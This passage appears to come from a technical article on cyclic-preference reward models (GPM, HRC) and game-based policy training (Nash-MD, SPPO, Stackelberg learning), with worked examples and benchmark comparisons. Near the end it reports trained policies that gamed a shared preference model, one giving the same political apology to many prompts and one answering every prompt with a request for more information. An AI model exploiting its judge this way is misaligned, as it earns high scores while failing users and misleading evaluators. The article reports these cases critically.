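Suppose the network outputs a 0.8 probability that a wins when a comes first, and a 0.4 probability that b wins when b comes first. Then f(x, a, b) = ½(0.8 + (1 − 0.4)) = 0.7 and f(x, b, a) = ½(0.4 + (1 − 0.8)) = 0.3, which add up to 1.

Comparing every pair among K responses in both orders takes K(K − 1) runs of the network, which is 90 runs for 10 responses and 9,900 for 100. A reward model takes only K runs, one per response. The difference matters most when ranking many candidates, since some training methods compare only two responses per prompt.

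### A vector for each response

The General Preference Model (GPM), which Zhang and colleagues first released in 2024, needs only one run per response. The network turns each response into a vector, and a simple formula compares any two vectors. If a has the vector (a₁, a₂) and b has (b₁, b₂), the score of the pair is

s(a, b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁,

and a beats b with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s(a, b))). Swapping a and b reverses the sign of the score, so the complement rule always holds. This kind of product is called skew-symmetric. For longer vectors, the formula adds up the same expression over successive pairs of coordinates.

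Geometrically, the score is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from a to b. This lets three vectors form a cycle. To reproduce the cyclic table, give A, B and C vectors of length 0.895 at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°:

- A = (0.895, 0)
- B = (−0.447, 0.775)
- C = (−0.447, −0.775)

Each action is 120° before the next, so the scores of A over B, B over C and C over A are all 0.895² × sin 120° = 0.693, or ln 2. This score gives the table's probability of 2/3.

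Two coordinates are enough for any three actions whose preference probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (14.67, 0.20) and (0, 0.20) reproduce the ordered table. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every response has the vector (r, 1), because the score is then r(a) − r(b). Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough vectors can represent any preference matrix of this kind, and K coordinates always suffice for K responses. In their experiments, they used two to eight coordinates, scaled every vector to length 1, and weighted each pair of coordinates according to the prompt.

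An equivalent formula had already appeared in a 2016 model for games and sports, which gives each player two vectors, a "blade" and a "chest" (Lee and Chen, 2025, *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*). Fitting such vectors is difficult because the likelihood isn't concave. Makhijani and Ugander's theorem implies that this is true of any vector model that can represent cycles.

Lee and Chen avoid this problem by estimating the matrix of log-odds directly. They limit its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which favours matrices that short vectors can approximate. Finding the best fit is then a convex problem. If the limit on complexity stays fixed and each pair of n items has a chance p of being compared, the average squared error in the probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/√(pn), and no method can improve on this rate. Assuming only moderate transitivity doesn't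 make the error shrink as n grows. In their best predictive model of professional StarCraft II matches, over 70% of player triples violated strong transitivity. The method works on a fixed list of items, so it can't predict preferences for a response nobody has compared.

### How well the vectors predict preferences

To test GPM on cycles, Zhang and colleagues built datasets from responses rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They judged each pair in a cycle by a different quality, so that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. GPM predicted all the comparisons correctly, while a Bradley–Terry reward got between 50% and 63% right. No set of scores can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so the most Bradley–Terry could have achieved was two thirds.

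They also tested both models on RewardBench, where each item has a better and a worse response. With Gemma-2B as the base model, accuracy was 74.9% for Bradley–Terry and 82.3% for the best version of GPM. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was 90.6% and 91.9%.

Cycles can't directly explain these gains, because scores alone could rank every RewardBench pair correctly. The larger gain also depends on the baseline. When *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* retrained both models on Gemma-2B, Bradley–Terry reached 79.8% and GPM 81.0%, so the gap fell from 7.4 points to 1.2.

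### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Vectors with few coordinates can't always represent a response that beats every response in a cycle, such as the compromise reply D, which beats A, B and C with probability 2/3 each. The three vectors at 120° sum to zero, so any fourth vector's scores against them also sum to zero, and D can't beat all three. Adding two coordinates solves the problem. If the new coordinates are (1, 0) for A, B and C, and D's full vector is (0, 0, 0, −ln 2), then D beats each of the others with a score of ln 2.

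*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, a May 2026 paper, proposes a more direct solution, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC). Its score for a pair is a reward difference plus a GPM term:

s(a, b) = r(a) − r(b) + (skew-symmetric product of the vectors of a and b).

D then needs only a higher reward. The paper bases this design on a theorem that splits any preference function's log-odds into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part gives each action a score equal to its average log-odds against all actions, including itself. The cyclic part is the remainder, which averages to zero for every action. For the ordered table, the split is as follows.

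| | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | −0.78 | 0.98 |
| B over C | 2.94 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| C over A | −0.20 | −1.18 | 0.98 |

The ordered table has a large cyclic part even though its majorities contain no cycle. Its transitive part ranks B above A, even though A is the Condorcet winner, so removing the cyclic part can change which action comes first. The split between transitive and cyclic parts also depends on how much weight each action has in the average, just as Borda scores depend on the mix of opponents.

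The trained HRC model doesn't fully separate ordinary scores from cyclic preferences. The GPM term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, their average was about (0.13, −0.51), so the term also contained an ordinary score for each response.

On RewardBench 2, which asks a model to pick the best of several responses, the best HRC version scored 57.6% with Gemma-2B, against 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for GPM. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best HRC version scored 71.0%, and Bradley–Terry and GPM both scored 70.1%.

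### Training policies through a game

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats policy training as a game. Two policies respond to the same prompt, and each policy's objective is for the preference model to prefer its response to the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing while the other stays the same. If the policies can be any distributions over responses, an equilibrium policy is a von Neumann winner.

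In practice, each policy also pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the model before this training. The preference model may be unreliable on responses unlike those it learned from, and the reference policy may be known to be safe. For one prompt, the first player's payoff is

W(π, π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

Here W is the win rate of π against π′, and KL(π, μ) is the average of ln(π(a)/μ(a)) over responses a drawn from π. The parameter τ sets the size of the penalty. When τ is positive, there is exactly one equilibrium.

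The penalty changes the equilibrium. In the uneven table, where A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6 and C beats A with 0.7, the von Neumann winner plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57. If the reference policy plays all three equally often and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities are 0.28, 0.20 and 0.52. C beats this mixture about 54% of the time, so the mixture is not a von Neumann winner.

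Munos and colleagues find the equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent. With step size η, one update goes as follows:

1. Build an opponent between the current policy and the reference policy by multiplying π(a)^(1 − ητ) by μ(a)^(ητ) for each response, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.
2. Calculate each response's probability of beating a response drawn from this opponent.
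3. Multiply the opponent's probability of each response by exp(η × that winning probability), and rescale again to get the new policy.

Suppose the current policy for the uneven table plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Let η = 1 and τ = 0.1, and let the reference policy be uniform.

| | Current policy | Opponent | Chance of beating opponent | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.573 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
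| B | 0.200 | 0.213 | 0.292 | 0.172 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.213 | 0.593 | 0.233 |

The update moves probability towards C because C beats A, the policy's most probable response. If the step size shrinks at the right rate, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, this bound reaches 0.01 after about 80,000 updates.

The guarantee covers the final policy. In many older methods for such games, only the average of all past policies converges, so a developer would have to store many copies of a large model. But the theorem assumes exact updates over every possible response. A language model has too many possible responses for this, so the practical version samples one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, then raises or lowers the log-probability of the first response in proportion to f − 1/2 − τ ln(π(a)/μ(a)).

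Munos and colleagues tested this version on summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. They varied how close the opponent was to the reference policy. The best of their 14 models was trained against an opponent close to the current policy, with a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy. It beat every other model, including one trained only against itself (59% of the time), one trained only against the reference policy (84%) and an RLHF model (60%). The first two comparisons are good evidence for a mixed opponent, since the preference model and training settings were the same. The researchers caution that the comparison with RLHF isn't fair, because the quality of the preference and reward models could also explain the difference.

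### Faster convergence

Simple self-play can circle an equilibrium or move away from it. For example, in a game where one player chooses x to make the product xy small and the other chooses y to make it large, the equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step, and after 1,000 steps it is 145 times the starting distance.

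An extragradient method takes a trial step, calculates the gradients there, and then uses them to move from the original point. This accounts for the opponent's reaction. In the same game, the distance shrinks by about 0.5% per step, and after 1,000 steps it is 1/145 of the starting distance. Each step requires two gradient calculations. Optimistic methods have a similar effect but need only one new calculation per step because they reuse the previous gradient.

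In 2025, researchers applied both ideas to Nash learning. Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO) uses the first, and ONPO uses the second. Pásztor and colleagues list EGPO among the methods with strong guarantees for the final policy.

Some newer methods do not converge faster in theory. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), from 2024, has the policy write several responses to each prompt and uses the preference model to estimate each one's win rate against the others. It then changes each response's log-probability in proportion to its win rate minus 1/2. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) presents a version called DSPPO, which changes the weights of HRC's two parts between rounds. DSPPO's proven convergence rate is 1/√T, and only for the average policy, so any practical advantage must come from something other than a faster proven rate.

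General Preference Optimization (GPO), the training method that accompanies GPM, uses log-odds instead of win probabilities as the game's payoffs, which can change the equilibrium. Without a penalty, GPO's equilibrium for the uneven table gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.64, and B beats that mixture 51.7% of the time. A policy that reaches GPO's equilibrium may therefore lose to some responses more than half the time.

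### Letting one policy answer second

In Nash learning, each policy generates its response without access to the other's. In December 2025, Pásztor and colleagues proposed a sequential alternative called Stackelberg learning from human feedback. A Leader policy responds to the prompt, then a Follower policy receives that response and is trained to produce one that is preferred over it.

In the uneven table, the Follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. The Leader's best choice is C, the action whose worst defeat is smallest. Neither player needs to randomise if there are no penalties. With penalties, the Follower's best strategy has a simple formula that doesn't depend on the Leader's policy. The Leader then maximises an ordinary reward, which is a response's chance of beating the Follower's reply. This reward comes from the game, so preferences don't need to follow a latent reward.

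The Follower can also produce several different answers for one user. In the cyclic table, suppose a user's favourite is A, but the model doesn't know this. Two independent draws from the von Neumann winner include A 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. If the Leader instead picks the first answer at random and the Follower replies repeatedly, A appears within two answers 67% of the time and always within three, because the Follower doesn't repeat an answer until it has given all three. A Nash policy that avoided repetition would do equally well here.

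To save memory, Pásztor and colleagues used one language model as both Leader and Follower, and prompted it to improve the previous answer when it acted as the Follower. They weighted the Follower's part of the training loss five times as heavily as the Leader's. They built the preference model from five Bradley–Terry rewards, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with the last two favouring simpler and shorter answers. The probability that one answer beats another was the share of the five rewards that favoured it. For 57% of test prompts, these preferences contained a cycle among 20 responses. Some of those cycles may come from errors in the rewards, since three of the five were only 59–61% accurate on held-out comparisons.

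Starting from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the Leader tied with Nash-MD, winning 50.3% of comparisons. The Follower beat Nash-MD 59.4% of the time and beat the Leader 60.5% of the time. When Nash-MD received the same instruction to improve its own answers, the new answer won only 49.3% of the time, so training the Follower to improve answers made a difference. But the Follower's advantage over Nash-MD disappeared with larger models, where its win rate fell to 51.1% at 1.5 billion parameters and 49.3% at 3 billion.

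The experiments used the same preference model for training and evaluation, so a high score may not mean a good answer. The RLHF baseline gave the same apology about political topics to different prompts, but still beat the original model 59% of the time. One Stackelberg model, with equal weight on the two roles, replied to every prompt with a short request for more information, and its Leader beat the original model 85% of the time.

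Pásztor and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with feedback from a 70-billion-parameter judge. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares the model's responses with those of a fixed competitor. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers, rose from 9% before training to 35% for the Leader and 45% for the Follower. However, on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, the Follower's accuracy was 62%, compared with 67% for the original model. They didn't run Bradley–Terry or Nash-MD with the same 70-billion-parameter judge, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the sequential game.

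### Do the gains come from modelling cycles?

A policy trained on a general preference model may improve because the model represents cyclic preferences, but there are other possible reasons. The training generates fresh responses, the preference model may be larger or better, and the final judge may favour an irrelevant feature such as length.

Response length is a serious problem for the original GPM results. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with Bradley–Terry and GPM preference models, testing two preference model sizes with both SPPO and GPO. After three rounds, the models trained with GPM had higher raw win rates than those trained with Bradley–Terry in all four settings, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. But their responses were 17% to 65% longer, and their length-controlled win rates were 1.4 to 4.5 points lower.

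The experiments in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* separate the causes better because they used the same data to train every preference model and the same number of fresh responses in every round of policy training. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds.

| Preference model and training method | Preference model based on Gemma-2B | Preference model based on Llama-3.1-8B |
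|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| Bradley–Terry with SPPO | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| GPM with SPPO | 40.3% | 41.1% |
| HRC with SPPO | 43.0% | 40.6% |
| HRC with DSPPO | 44.8% | 41.9% |

Most of the improvement doesn't require modeling cycles, since Bradley–Terry alone accounts for 7.0 of the 11.7 points in the first column and 7.4 of the 8.8 in the second. In another experiment, with a 9-billion-parameter policy, it accounts for 10.4 of 13.8 points. Every run used fresh responses, so fresh data can't explain the differences between preference models. But none of these experiments included a run trained on a fixed set of responses, so they don't show how much fresh data contributed to the improvement common to all the models.

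A larger preference model doesn't explain the best result either. The Llama-based HRC model was much more accurate on RewardBench 2 than the Gemma-based one (70.7% against 57.1%), but it produced a weaker policy.

DSPPO's schedule tests the cyclic term more directly. In round t, it multiplies the reward difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t, so in the first round the reward counts double and the cyclic term has no weight. After that round, the policy was already ahead of Bradley–Terry, with 40.3% against 37.4% for the Gemma-based models and 39.8% against 38.9% for the Llama-based ones. The cyclic term can't have contributed directly to this lead. The reward might have improved from being trained alongside the vectors, or doubling it might have helped by making the preferences more decisive.

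The schedule multiplies the cyclic term by only 0.29 in the second round and 0.42 in the third. In an ablation with the Llama-based model, constant weights of 1 gave a final win rate of 40.6%. Reversing the schedule, so that the cyclic term counted double at first and the reward not at all, lowered the win rate to 38.7%. These results suggest that the reward is more useful than the cyclic term, at least early in training.

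The paper also checks for judge bias. One human annotator agreed with the automatic judge on 88% of 500 pairs. Three GPT judges ranked the Llama-based models in the same order, with HRC and DSPPO first, GPM second and Bradley–Terry last. But related judges may share biases, and some gaps are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Comparing policies on the same prompts can reduce the error in their difference.

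Most preference data include each response in only one comparison, so these models can't be trained directly on examples of cycles. A more decisive experiment would collect repeated human comparisons of several responses per prompt and train one HRC model on them. The same policy training would then be run with and without the cyclic term, keeping the reward's weight fixed, and people would judge the results.
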